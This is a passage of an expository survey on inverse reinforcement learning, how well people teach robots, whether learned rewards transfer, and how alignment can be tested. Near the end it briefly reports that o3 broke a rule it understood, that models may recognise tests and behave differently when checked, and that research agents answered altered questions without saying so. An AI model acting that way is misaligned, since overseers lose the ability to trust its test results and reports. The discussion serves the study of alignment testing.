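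The second model assumes that her choices become Boltzmann-rational as her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. She still chooses inferior options now and then, and how often she chooses each option shows how much she likes it relative to the others. To estimate the rewards, the observer takes the logarithm of each frequency, subtracts the average of these logarithms and divides by $\beta$. If she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, and $\beta$ is 1, the observer's estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Only the differences between these estimates are meaningful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's error shrinks on average as long as she learns fast enough and no option becomes vanishingly rare.

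| What the observer tries to recover | Person whose average regret vanishes | Person who converges to Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| Her eventual mix of choices | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The size of every preference | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

In the last column, only the most demanding goal has a proof, though weaker versions of the other two follow from it. For example, if every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, the action that the observer ranks first is at most 0.2 worse than the best. But the proved bound gets worse as the person's least frequent choice becomes rarer, and a careful person makes some choices very rarely. One conjecture is that some algorithm avoids this problem for a single repeated choice, so that its total error in predicting her mix of choices grows only with $\beta$ and the square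 root of the number of options times the number of rounds. A similar conjecture covers tasks with several states, and proving either would also settle the goal of finding the best action.

Both models assume that experience brings people closer to what they value. This is reasonable for films, because people learn from the ones that disappoint them. It fails for a smoker who wants to quit but whose latest choice, after thirty years, is still a cigarette. An observer that follows the simple rule would conclude that smoking is best.

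## Whether people teach well and whether a learner should assume it

Someone who knows that a machine is learning from her can choose what to show it, and BIO-IRL and the pragmatic robot both rely on her to choose well. People behave differently when they teach, usually in ways that help the learner. But few find the best lesson without help, and in one test a learner that assumed people were teaching well did no better than one that didn't assume they were teaching.

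### How close untrained teachers come

Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people online to teach the four navigation tasks they had used to test their algorithm. Each person taught one task. When participants clicked a square, the program drew the best route from there, so they couldn't take a wrong turn. They only had to decide where to start each demonstration and, in two of the tasks, how many to give. Cakmak and Lopes offered $4 to whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples.

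Half of the participants read only that they should choose the most informative paths. The other half read an explanation that a path is informative when it shows every kind of terrain and starts where several routes are almost equally good. The uncertainty in the table is the share of possible reward weights that the lesson did not rule out.

| Task | Best lessons, unguided | Best lessons, guided | Uncertainty, unguided | Uncertainty, guided | Uncertainty after the best lesson |
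|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two terrains, equally bad | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Two terrains, one ten times worse | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two goals, equally good | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| Two goals, one worth double | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Only 5 of the 40 unguided teachers gave a best lesson, compared with 17 of the 40 guided ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 experiments. For the uncertainty, the difference was statistically significant only in the second task. (The paper's text names the third, but its own figures point to the second.)

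Guidance helped, but even guided teachers gave lessons that were far from the best possible. Some people assumed that the longest path would teach the most. Others started very close to the goal, so their demonstrations left out useful information, as the mug owner's would if the trip never came near the rug.

*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) found the same pattern when people taught a program to sort things into categories. If two features out of six define a category, four examples are enough. The teacher shows one member, then another that differs in all four irrelevant features, and then two non-members that each differ from a member in one relevant feature. People often missed such sequences, and instructions improved their teaching in three domains. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that people's teaching habits suit human pupils, so there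 is little reason to expect them to suit an arbitrary machine. The instructions depend on the learner but not on the category, so a manufacturer could write them once for every owner.

### Showing and doing

A lesson can fall short of the best one and still teach a learner more than ordinary behaviour would. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people teaching a task with people simply performing it.

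Their model has three steps. A person who is doing the task chooses a path $j$ with probability $P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)$, which follows the Boltzmann formula. An observer uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a belief about the reward, $P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)$. A person who is showing the task then favours paths that lead the observer to the right belief:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

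The probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and the parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly she favours the most informative path.

In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. The two routes are equally long. If grass is fine, a person who is just making the trip takes each route half the time, and if grass is off limits, she always takes the pavement. An observer who starts with even odds and sees her on the pavement assigns probability 2/3 to grass being off limits. If she takes the grass, the observer is certain that it is fine. So with $\alpha = 1$, someone who wants to show that grass is fine takes the grass three times as often as the pavement. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability that she takes the grass approaches 1.

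In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 60 people walk to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned one if a partner, who would see their path but didn't know the goal, did well. For a goal up and to the right, moving right first could also mean heading for the lower right corner, so moving up first is clearer. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people with a partner took the clearer path on 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. They signalled the goal on the way even though reaching it would have revealed it. They also swerved on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

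The second experiment, with another 60 people, used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. People who were doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. People who were showing it went out of their way to visit different safe colours, and often walked back and forth over them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were doing the task. Extra steps over safe tiles lost no points, so the two groups scored about equally. In the mug owner's house, teaching this way would cause delays that do matter.

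Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard maximum-likelihood IRL program, which assumes every demonstrator is simply doing the task. It still came closer to the true reward when people had been showing rather than just doing the task, so it benefited from teaching without modeling it.

A learner that assumes no errors would have drawn a very different conclusion. Suppose someone stands next to a goal worth 10, steps onto a neighbouring tile and back, and then enters the goal. Both tiles are the same safe colour, and stepping onto either gives reward $c$. If the learner's discount factor is 0.9, it compares 10 for going straight in with $c + 0.9c + 8.1$ for the detour. The detour is optimal only if $1.9c \ge 1.9$, so the learner infers that a safe tile is worth at least 1 and rules out the true value of 0. The program in the experiment avoided this error because it allowed for mistakes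 and because Ho and colleagues restricted every tile except the goal to a reward of zero or less. Because good teaching includes suboptimal moves like this detour, it misleads a learner that assumes optimal behaviour, even though it helps one that allows for mistakes.

### Four pairings of human and robot

If people teach, a robot could try to learn even more by interpreting their demonstrations as teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later extended their account to how observers interpret such demonstrations, in *Communication in Action*. Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. In their terms, a literal human just does the task, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A pedagogic human chooses demonstrations that inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she has done so.

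The lawn example can show how much each mistake matters. Suppose the robot's next errand is on the far side of another lawn. Going round loses 3 points if grass is fine, crossing loses 10 if it isn't, and asking first always loses 0.5. After seeing the human on the pavement, a literal robot still gives grass a one-in-three chance of being fine. Going round would lose 1 point on average, so it asks. A pedagogic robot reasons that she would have taken the grass if she could, and it goes round without asking. If grass is fine half the time, and a pedagogic human always takes it when she can, the average results are:

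| Human | Robot | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | −0.25 |
| Literal | Literal | −0.375 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | −0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, apart from possible ties, in every game where the human and the robot share one payoff. Let $U$ be the payoff, with a first subscript for the human and a second for the robot, each 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. The proof assumes that each robot responds in the best possible way to the human it expects. It also assumes that a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would. Then

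$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}.$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, so the literal robot can't do better with her. The second is the assumption that the pedagogic human's attempts to teach don't make things worse. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The argument doesn't require the human to be rational.

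Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust, and the proof shows that its worst case is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. But the proof doesn't show that a designer should always choose the literal robot, because the better choice depends on how many people teach. In the lawn example, the pedagogic robot does 0.25 points better than the literal one with a pedagogic human and 0.375 points worse with a literal human. It therefore does better on average if more than 60% of people are pedagogic.

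### The surprise with real people

Milli and Dragan next gave both robots the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment and counted how often each robot picked the right reward function out of the eight. The literal robot was more accurate with people who were just doing the task, as the proof predicts. It was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, although the pedagogic robot should have done better with them. This second difference was not statistically significant, so the safe reading is that expecting good teaching did not help the robot, even when people were trying to teach.

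The pedagogic robot did win when Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly. So the problem was a mismatch between the model and real teachers, although the model used the settings that had best matched people's demonstrations in earlier work.

Part of the mismatch is that some people who were told to teach didn't. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were told to do the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

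This only partly explains the surprising result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and these differences hurt the pedagogic robot more than the literal one. The evidence comes from one group of people on small grids, so we can't tell from it how large the problem would be elsewhere. It is directly relevant to BIO-IRL, which Brown and Niekum didn't test with human teachers.

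To give the robot a better model of people, Milli and Dragan tried one in which a person acts pedagogically at some steps and literally at others. It predicted the teachers' actions far better than a purely pedagogic or purely literal model, but a robot that used it inferred the reward no more accurately.

### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan explain this result with a small example, adapted here to use mugs. A robot watches nine people, each with a full mug, and has to work out which of them mind spills.

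| | Walks round the rug | Leaves the mug on the sofa | Crosses the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people who mind spills | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six people who don't | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A gives exactly these frequencies. For people who don't mind spills, it predicts that one third leave the mug and two thirds cross. Model B swaps those two fractions and is otherwise the same. The probability of all nine actions is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$ under Model A and $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$ under Model B, so they are four times as likely under Model A.

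To infer what people want, the robot turns each model round with Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Both models get the people who walk round or cross exactly right, so only the three who leave their mugs matter. Under Model A, leaving the mug is equally likely for both types, and the robot gives each of the three a probability of 1/2 of being the type they are. Under Model B, it gives 1/3 to the one who minds spills and 2/3 to each of the two who don't. The probability of getting all three right is

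$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.125 \ \text{ for A}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.148 \ \text{ for B}.$$

The model that predicts worse infers better. The paper misprints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion.

Model B does better here only because the robot's starting odds are wrong. The robot starts with even odds that a person minds spills, but twice as many people don't mind as do, and Model B's mistake happens to compensate. With starting odds of one to two, Model A would also score 0.148. More generally, no model can infer better on average than the true model with the true starting odds.

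But a robot in a real house has neither, so a model that predicts behavior better can easily make worse inferences. A new model might be much better at predicting how fast the owner walks, which has nothing to do with spills, but slightly worse at predicting which way she goes. Its overall accuracy would rise while its inferences about the rug got worse. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for the accuracy of their inferences, but the computation is much harder. This problem, like the long plans in the previous section, is a reason not to judge a human model by its predictions alone.

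### Keeping the learner simple and helping the teacher

Milli and Dragan propose leaving the robot literal and helping the human teach better. The second inequality in their proof supports this, since better teaching raises the payoff with a literal robot, and a person who forgets to teach is no worse off than before. A simple robot may also be easier to teach, because people can work out how it will interpret them. It should still allow for mistakes, or it will misinterpret the loops and detours in a good lesson.

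Several newer studies have tried to train the teacher. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, had 20 novices teach a robot arm to reach a point by rating eight of its movements with a slider. During training, half of them saw the ideal rating next to their own. Some ideal ratings are hard to guess. For example, a big movement that lands exactly on the target gets the lowest rating, because the reward penalises big movements to keep the arm smooth. After training, the robot's error fell by 89% for the half who had seen the ideal ratings and did not change significantly for the others.

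Sun and colleagues then tested the novices on a new skill, reaching a line. The guided group's ratings were 64% closer to the ideal than before. The robot's error fell by 70%. The paper attributes this drop to the training, but it was not statistically significant. The two skills have the same penalty on big movements, so this was a fairly easy test of whether good teaching carries over.

People can also learn to give feedback in the form a learner expects. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied people who compare two short stretches of a journey. Most learners assume that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. A learner could instead assume that people prefer the stretch with better decisions, meaning less regret.

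One stretch of driving can collect more reward than another and still lead to a lower final total. Suppose the driver starts ten moves from a goal worth 50 points, each move loses 1 point and each coin is worth 1. Driving three moves away from the goal and collecting two coins scores −1, while driving three moves toward it scores −3. But the first stretch leaves the driver thirteen moves from the goal instead of seven, so the final total is 4 points lower.

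After training in either rule, people's choices fitted it significantly better. Training in the regret rule led to better learned rewards, but training in the simpler rule led to comparatively poor ones. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the simpler rule carried over, probably because learning the regret rule and then a new game tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question also helped in some settings. The researchers note that the distinction between the rules matters less for today's language models, whose training mostly compares single answers rather than long sequences of decisions.

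A learner can help its teacher by reporting what it has understood. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) consider a robot that several family members teach to set the table. As in the example of the cut-off between 0 and 1, a teacher who knows the answer can rule out more possibilities in each round than a robot that asks its own questions, but only if she knows what the robot has already learned. If her brother taught it on Thursday where the cup goes, she may waste her turn on Friday by teaching that again.

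Their robot therefore begins her turn by showing her two table settings and saying which one it believes is better. It chooses the pair that best corrects her underestimate of what it knows. In simulations with 20 features, the robot needed about 32 rounds to learn the reward well when it asked its own questions, and about 16 when it had a fully informed teacher. With four teachers who took turns and didn't see each other's lessons, it needed about 22 rounds, or 19 if it made these statements.

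With 101 real people and a simulated co-teacher, the statements also improved what the robot finally learned, but the effect was small, at most 0.30 standard deviations. Mirenzi and Admoni also ran blocks in which the robot asked the questions, but they don't analyse them in this paper. So the paper doesn't show whether real teachers beat a robot that asks good questions, which a designer choosing between the two would need to know.

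### When people choose what to teach

All these experiments measured how well people convey a goal that researchers gave them, which is easier than conveying their own values.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, let participants choose what to teach an AI. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the proposal is rejected, neither gets anything. Some participants knew that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. Across five studies, they changed their answers to teach it to propose fair splits, even when they couldn't benefit themselves. They kept answering this way when they later played again, knowing that they were no longer training an AI.

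A literal learner could misread this lesson. If someone rejects $2 out of $10, it infers that she would rather have nothing, when she was showing the AI how to behave and might gladly have taken the $2 with no AI watching. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same researchers had people train an AI to respond to offers, and participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned more. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as people passing on their intuitions and biases. The participants could equally have been acting on a considered view about fairness, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

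Developers can't avoid the problem by telling people less, because privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose when they train AI on people's behaviour. Treiman, Ho and Kool point out in *Opting In?* (2026) that such a notice may change what people do, including when they use chatbots. A literal learner is a sensible default, but more of the people it learns from will know that they are teaching it.

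Users of language models teach mostly in words, by writing instructions and picking examples. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that, in a teaching game, language was more likely than demonstration to convey fine distinctions, but it suffered more when teacher and learner perceived things differently.

Many users also need help wording their instructions. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) cites evidence that most people are poor at refining their instructions by trial and error. The user gives a brief instruction and a few judgements about which of two answers is better, and the paper's method compiles them into a fuller instruction for the model. This makes teaching easier without assuming that the user is good at it, although the evaluation relied on an AI judge that may have its own biases.

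Better tools for stating preferences don't help if the preferences are a poor guide to what helps people. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) found that the plans people prefer can differ from the plans that help them finish a task, partly because style sways their judgement. Its suggestions include bringing in experts and teaching users to look past superficial features. *Beyond expert users* (2026) criticises tests of shopping assistants for simulating customers who already know everything they want. It argues that an assistant should help people form their preferences, because a customer who has learned nothing about the products can't check the recommendations. Helping in this way also lets the assistant influence the preferences it is supposed to learn.

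Current assistants often don't tell people that their instructions are incomplete. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three AI agents that search for sources and write reports. When a request left out important details, the agents could return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without mentioning that anything was missing. Someone with a medical question might then follow advice that doesn't apply to her. If the agent first stated how it had understood the request, as Mirenzi and Admoni's robot does, she could correct any misunderstanding before relying on the answer.

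## Whether a taught reward holds in new situations and can be checked

Even if a person teaches a robot well and it understands her correctly, it can misbehave when she moves house, because rewards that lead to the same behavior in one house can lead to different behavior in the next. She can narrow the possibilities by teaching in several places, or she can test the robot before she trusts it in a new one. In theory, both take surprisingly little effort, but the guarantees hold only if the robot notices everything she cares about and behaves in a test as it would at any other time.

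### The same grid with a wet floor

In the six-cell grid, a complete lesson teaches the learner that white cells have a negative weight and that the grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad. If the true weights are (−1, −5) and the learner settles on (−1, −3), it makes no mistakes in this grid.

Suppose the bottom row is wet, so that each attempt to leave a bottom cell succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. This changes the transitions but not the cells or their rewards. From the top right, the discounted white-cell count for the way round now averages 5.56, up from 4.10.

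| Weights | Through the grey cell | Way round, dry floor | Way round, wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (−1, −5) | −6.31 | −4.10 | −5.56 |
| Learned (−1, −3) | −4.51 | −4.10 | −5.56 |

On the dry floor, the best path under both rewards goes around the grey cell. On the wet floor, the learner cuts through the grey cell and loses 0.75 of true reward. The same happens with any learned grey weight between −2.54 and −4.17. More dry-floor demonstrations from an error-free teacher could not have ruled those weights out.

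A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who always acts optimally, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, even unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person in one environment can't guarantee that the inferred reward will work in another. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, two rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can rank policies in opposite orders.

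Suppose the mug owner sometimes carries two full mugs at once, and spills coffee one time in ten on her hard floor. One reward gives −10 for a spill and 0 for a dry trip, an average of −1. Another gives +80 for a spill and −10 for a dry trip, which also averages −1. On this floor, she would make the same choices under either reward, and the same mistakes equally often. On a thick carpet, where she spills one time in five, the first reward averages −2 and the second averages +8, so a robot with the second reward would carry two mugs whenever it could.

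In general, suppose the chance of a spill is $p$ in the old house and $q$ in the new one. Adding $(1-p)X$ to the reward for a spill and subtracting $pX$ from the reward for a dry trip changes the average by

$$p(1-p)X - (1-p)pX = 0 \ \text{ in the old house}, \qquad q(1-p)X - (1-q)pX = (q-p)X \ \text{ in the new one}.$$

A large enough $X$ reverses the robot's preference, however close $q$ is to $p$. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. A bonus of 90 now and a penalty of 100 at the next step cancel out at $\gamma = 0.9$ but add up to −5 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

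This is a worst case, and few designers would include +80 for spilling coffee among a robot's possible rewards. As before, restricting the possible rewards can remove such pairs. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state removes this one, because the −10 for arriving with dry mugs would then apply to trips with one mug too. So a short list of sensible features helps a reward transfer, as long as it leaves out nothing important.

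### Teaching in several environments

A learner that sees the same person in a second environment can rule out rewards that fit only the first. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies people who trade off reward against keeping their choices random, which leads to a formula much like the Boltzmann one. If $\alpha$ is the weight they put on randomness, their reward must have the form

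$$r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The learner can observe the policy $\pi$, but the value $V(s)$ can be any number in each state, and each choice of values gives a different reward that fits the policy. A second environment gives a second equation for the same reward, with its own values. If the two environments differ enough, or if the person uses two different discount factors, only one reward satisfies both equations, up to an added constant. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because here the learner sees more than one environment and the reward can't depend on which state an action leads to.

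Amin and Singh worked out how few environments an error-free demonstrator needs if the learner can design them freely. To find the best state, their learner puts the states in pairs and has the person choose, for each pair, whether to stay in one state or move to the other. Each round eliminates half the candidates. The learner then finds the worst state the same way.

The learner then measures every other state against those two. In the mug example, the kitchen is worth 0, bare floor −1, and standing on the rug with a full mug −10. Bare floor is worth 0.9 when these values are rescaled so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. To find this value, the learner builds a world in which the owner can stay on the floor forever or take a gamble that leaves her either in the kitchen or on the rug for good. She stays on the floor when the chance of the kitchen is 50%, 75% or 87.5%, but gambles when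 it is 93.75%, so the floor is worth between 0.875 and 0.9375. Each further choice halves that range.

One environment can contain such a choice for every state, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the accuracy. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough. But the learner has to see what the person would do in every state of each one. Also, nobody can build a house where a step to the left leads to the kitchen 87.5% of the time and otherwise leaves the person on the rug forever.

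Amin and Singh therefore also consider a learner that can only move the walls of a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Another square, $y$, may be worth nothing to it, or something less than $x$. The learner can move the walls so that $x$ is eleven steps away and $y$ is four. If the agent now goes to $y$, and its discount factor is 0.8, then $y$ is worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, of what $x$ is worth.

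Their algorithm picks the maze that would rule out the largest volume of possible rewards in the worst case. It needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible plan. They tested it on 10 × 10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, a standard IRL method misjudged some square by more than 5 on average, even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best of ten settings. A series of well-chosen mazes was effective at identifying the rewards. However, the algorithm measures progress by volume, which Brown and Niekum showed can be misleading.

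A household robot can't choose the layout of its owner's home, but it will still face new tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a robot acts in one task after another, and a person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the robot surprises her. The paper notes that the cooperative games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take place in a single environment and so leave the reward function ambiguous.

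### When the learner cannot see what matters

More environments don't help a robot that can't tell a full mug from an empty one. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much such a gap could matter. They describe what the learner perceives by a matrix $A$, which turns the true features into the ones the learner has. With the true weights $w^*$ scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is

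$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{\,v:\ Av = 0,\ \lVert v \rVert \le 1} w^* \cdot v.$$

Here $v$ is a change in the true features that the learner can't perceive. The risk is the largest change in the true reward that a $v$ of length 1 could cause. It is 0 if the learner can perceive everything that affects the true reward and 1 if it can perceive none of it.

The mug owner's weights of −1 for time and −9 for spills become −0.11 and −0.99 when scaled to length 1. A robot that can't measure time has a teaching risk of 0.11, and one that can't tell whether the mug is full has a teaching risk of 0.99.

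If the learner copies everything it can perceive in the teacher's behaviour, their true rewards differ by at most $\rho$ times the distance between their feature counts. For example, the owner's detour with a full mug takes 3.44 discounted units of time. A robot that perceives only time can match this exactly by standing on the rug for three steps with a full mug. By her reward, this loses about 22 points, the most the bound allows.

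Even an optimal policy can be the wrong one to demonstrate if the learner notices only some of what determines the reward. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that notices only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step. To this learner, going left and alternating between the first two cells looks identical, and that averages −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, she averages only 0.25, but a learner that matches her averages at least −0.25.

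Haug and colleagues also prove that, given some technical conditions, truly optimal behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express when the teaching risk is above zero. A robot that can't see what is in the mug faces this problem when its owner sometimes takes a detour round the rug and sometimes crosses it. Whether the robot assumes delays are bad or good, one of the two routes looks like a mistake. A learner that expects noise may attribute this to carelessness, but one that checks how well its features explain her behaviour could ask what it is missing. Brown and colleagues point to recent methods that let robots do this.

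Haug and colleagues propose teaching features as well as demonstrations, for example by installing a sensor. Their algorithm adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most. In grid worlds with 100 true features, it consistently beat adding features at random. It did slightly worse than trying out every feature on a simulated learner, which takes far longer and requires knowing how the learner learns. The bound also proved pessimistic, since learners with a fairly high risk often did well. But the teacher has to know the true weights and what the learner perceives, and may not know the latter, as when an owner doesn't realize that her robot can't detect coffee.

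### A driver's test for robots

Someone who can't be sure that a lesson worked can test the result. Brown and colleagues propose an equivalent of a driver's test, a short set of questions that any robot can take, however it learned. They call a robot with policy $\pi'$ $\epsilon$-aligned with a person whose reward is $R$ if

$$V^{*}_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

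so that by her reward it never loses more than $\epsilon$, wherever it starts. A good test is short, rarely passes a robot that fails this standard, and rarely fails one that meets it.

The test builds on the inequalities of the set-cover algorithm but makes them strict. For every best action $a$ and every worse action $b$, the robot's weights $w'$ must satisfy

$$w' \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) > 0.$$

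This excludes the rewards on the edge of the class, which made the original guarantee fail. In the six-cell grid, the conditions left after removing redundant ones are $w_0 < 0$ and $w_1 < 2.539\,w_0$. A robot with weights (0, −1) fails the first, and one with weights (−1, −2) fails the second. If a robot satisfies both, every policy that is optimal under its own reward is also optimal under the tester's.

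The number of questions depends on what the robot can report. In the table, $k$ is the number of features, and $d$ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed | In the six-cell grid |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward for particular states | At most $k$ | 2 |
| Its values for states and actions | At most $k(d+1)$ | 4 |
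| Which of two trajectories it prefers | Enough pairs to cover every inequality | 2 |

In the second and third cases, the tester works out the weights from the answers and then checks the inequalities. In the last case, each answer checks one inequality directly. Brown and colleagues give an example where a robot has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. The tester can determine whether the robot is aligned there with two comparisons, checking whether it prefers reaching the goal to wandering on land, and whether it prefers walking on land to walking through water.

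Many robots can't report rewards or preferences, so the tester can only watch what they do. No finite number of observations can prove that such a robot is aligned, because it may act at random and happen to choose well each time. A robot that makes a dangerous choice 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of making none in 20 independent observations. Brown and colleagues therefore try three shortcuts. The most accurate one takes the demonstrations that the set-cover algorithm would choose for teaching, hides the actions, and asks the robot what it would do in each state. On random grids it was almost always right, though it occasionally passed a misaligned robot. Teaching theory is useful here because the examples that best teach a reward also work well for testing alignment with it.

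### Two environments that test all the others

A robot that passes a test in one house may still fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments are enough to test a robot for every environment with the same states, provided the reward depends only on the state.

They use Amin and Singh's gambles but don't need to search, because the tester already knows the right answers. For the mug owner, bare floor is worth 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the first environment, the gamble offers an 89% chance of the kitchen, so an aligned robot should stay on the floor. In the second, the chance is 91%, so it should gamble. A robot that passes both must value the floor between 0.89 and 0.91, which corresponds to a spill weight between about −8.1 and −10.1 when the time weight is −1. A robot with a spill weight of −2 values the floor at only 0.67. It would gamble in the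 first environment and fail, although it behaved perfectly in its owner's living room.

Each environment contains a gamble like this for every state except the best and the worst. If the margin on either side is $\delta$, passing both tests means that the robot's rescaled reward is within $\delta$ of the person's in every state. Over a whole run, the two rewards then value any policy within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of each other. The robot can overvalue its own plan by that much and undervalue the best plan by as much again, so it loses at most

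$$\epsilon = \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 0.2 on a scale where the best possible total is 10.

Learning the reward from scratch would take a number of environments that grows with the number of states. Two are enough here for the same reason as in the cut-off example, where a teacher who knows the answer needs only one point on each side. But even with two environments, in a house with 1,000 states, the tester has to know what the robot would do in almost 2,000 situations, all as artificial as Amin and Singh's.

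The theorem also needs two conditions that Brown and colleagues don't state. The margin depends on the discount factor, so the guarantee can't cover all discount factors, although they claim it does. With the same margin of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the possible loss rises to 2. Their proof also divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero for a robot that values every state equally. Such a robot is rational whatever it does, so it could pass both tests and then do anything elsewhere. With 12 gambles in each environment, random choices would pass only about once in 17 million attempts, but no test of behaviour can rule out such a robot completely.

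### Testing with preferences instead of a known reward

In all these tests, the tester knows her own reward function, but the mug owner doesn't know hers. Brown and colleagues let someone like the mug owner compare pairs of trajectories, then turn her answers into a test. They drop repeated and redundant questions, and those where the two options are almost equally good, since an acceptable robot could disagree with her about those. A robot passes if it gives the same answer she did to every remaining question.

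They tried this in a driving simulator, with a simulated person whose reward was hidden from the program that built the test. The best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them kept only six of the simulated person's 100 comparisons. Accuracy improved little after the first 50 comparisons. Tests for real people will probably need more than six, because that was the length of only one successful test and the simulated person's preferences followed a linear reward exactly.

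In a pilot study that used the researchers' own preferences, the method's accuracy in judging whether candidate rewards were aligned peaked at 72% across several settings. The candidates were chosen so that guessing would get about half right. To decide which rewards were truly aligned, the researchers looked at one trajectory for each and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because a reward can produce one good drive and still fail in situations that the drive never reached. The pilot shows that the method can run on human answers, but it provides little evidence about how often the method would detect a dangerous robot.

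### What a passing grade depends on

Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes an optimal action under some fixed reward. This assumption lets the tester use a few answers to infer how the robot will act in thousands of untested situations. A robot that plans badly, or that follows one rule on weekdays and another at weekends, can answer all six questions correctly and still behave differently on the road. The assumption is particularly doubtful for large neural networks, since training them with a reward doesn't guarantee that they optimize any single reward.

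The proofs for a single environment also assume that the tester and robot use the same features. If the robot's reward depends on a feature that isn't on the tester's list, two trajectories that look equivalent to her may receive very different rewards, and she won't think to ask about them. Brown and colleagues reply that a test built on an approximate reward can still be useful. That is true of a test meant to catch common faults, but the proofs no longer guarantee its results.

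The robot's answers must also match how it would act. The developer of a small planning program can ensure this by having the program compute its answers from the reward it uses for planning. The developer of a language model has no such assurance. In METR's tests, o3 broke a rule even though it would have answered questions about that rule correctly. There is also evidence from 2025 and 2026 that models can sometimes recognise tests, so a pass may show only how a model behaves when it believes someone is checking.

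### Machines that demonstrate their own objectives

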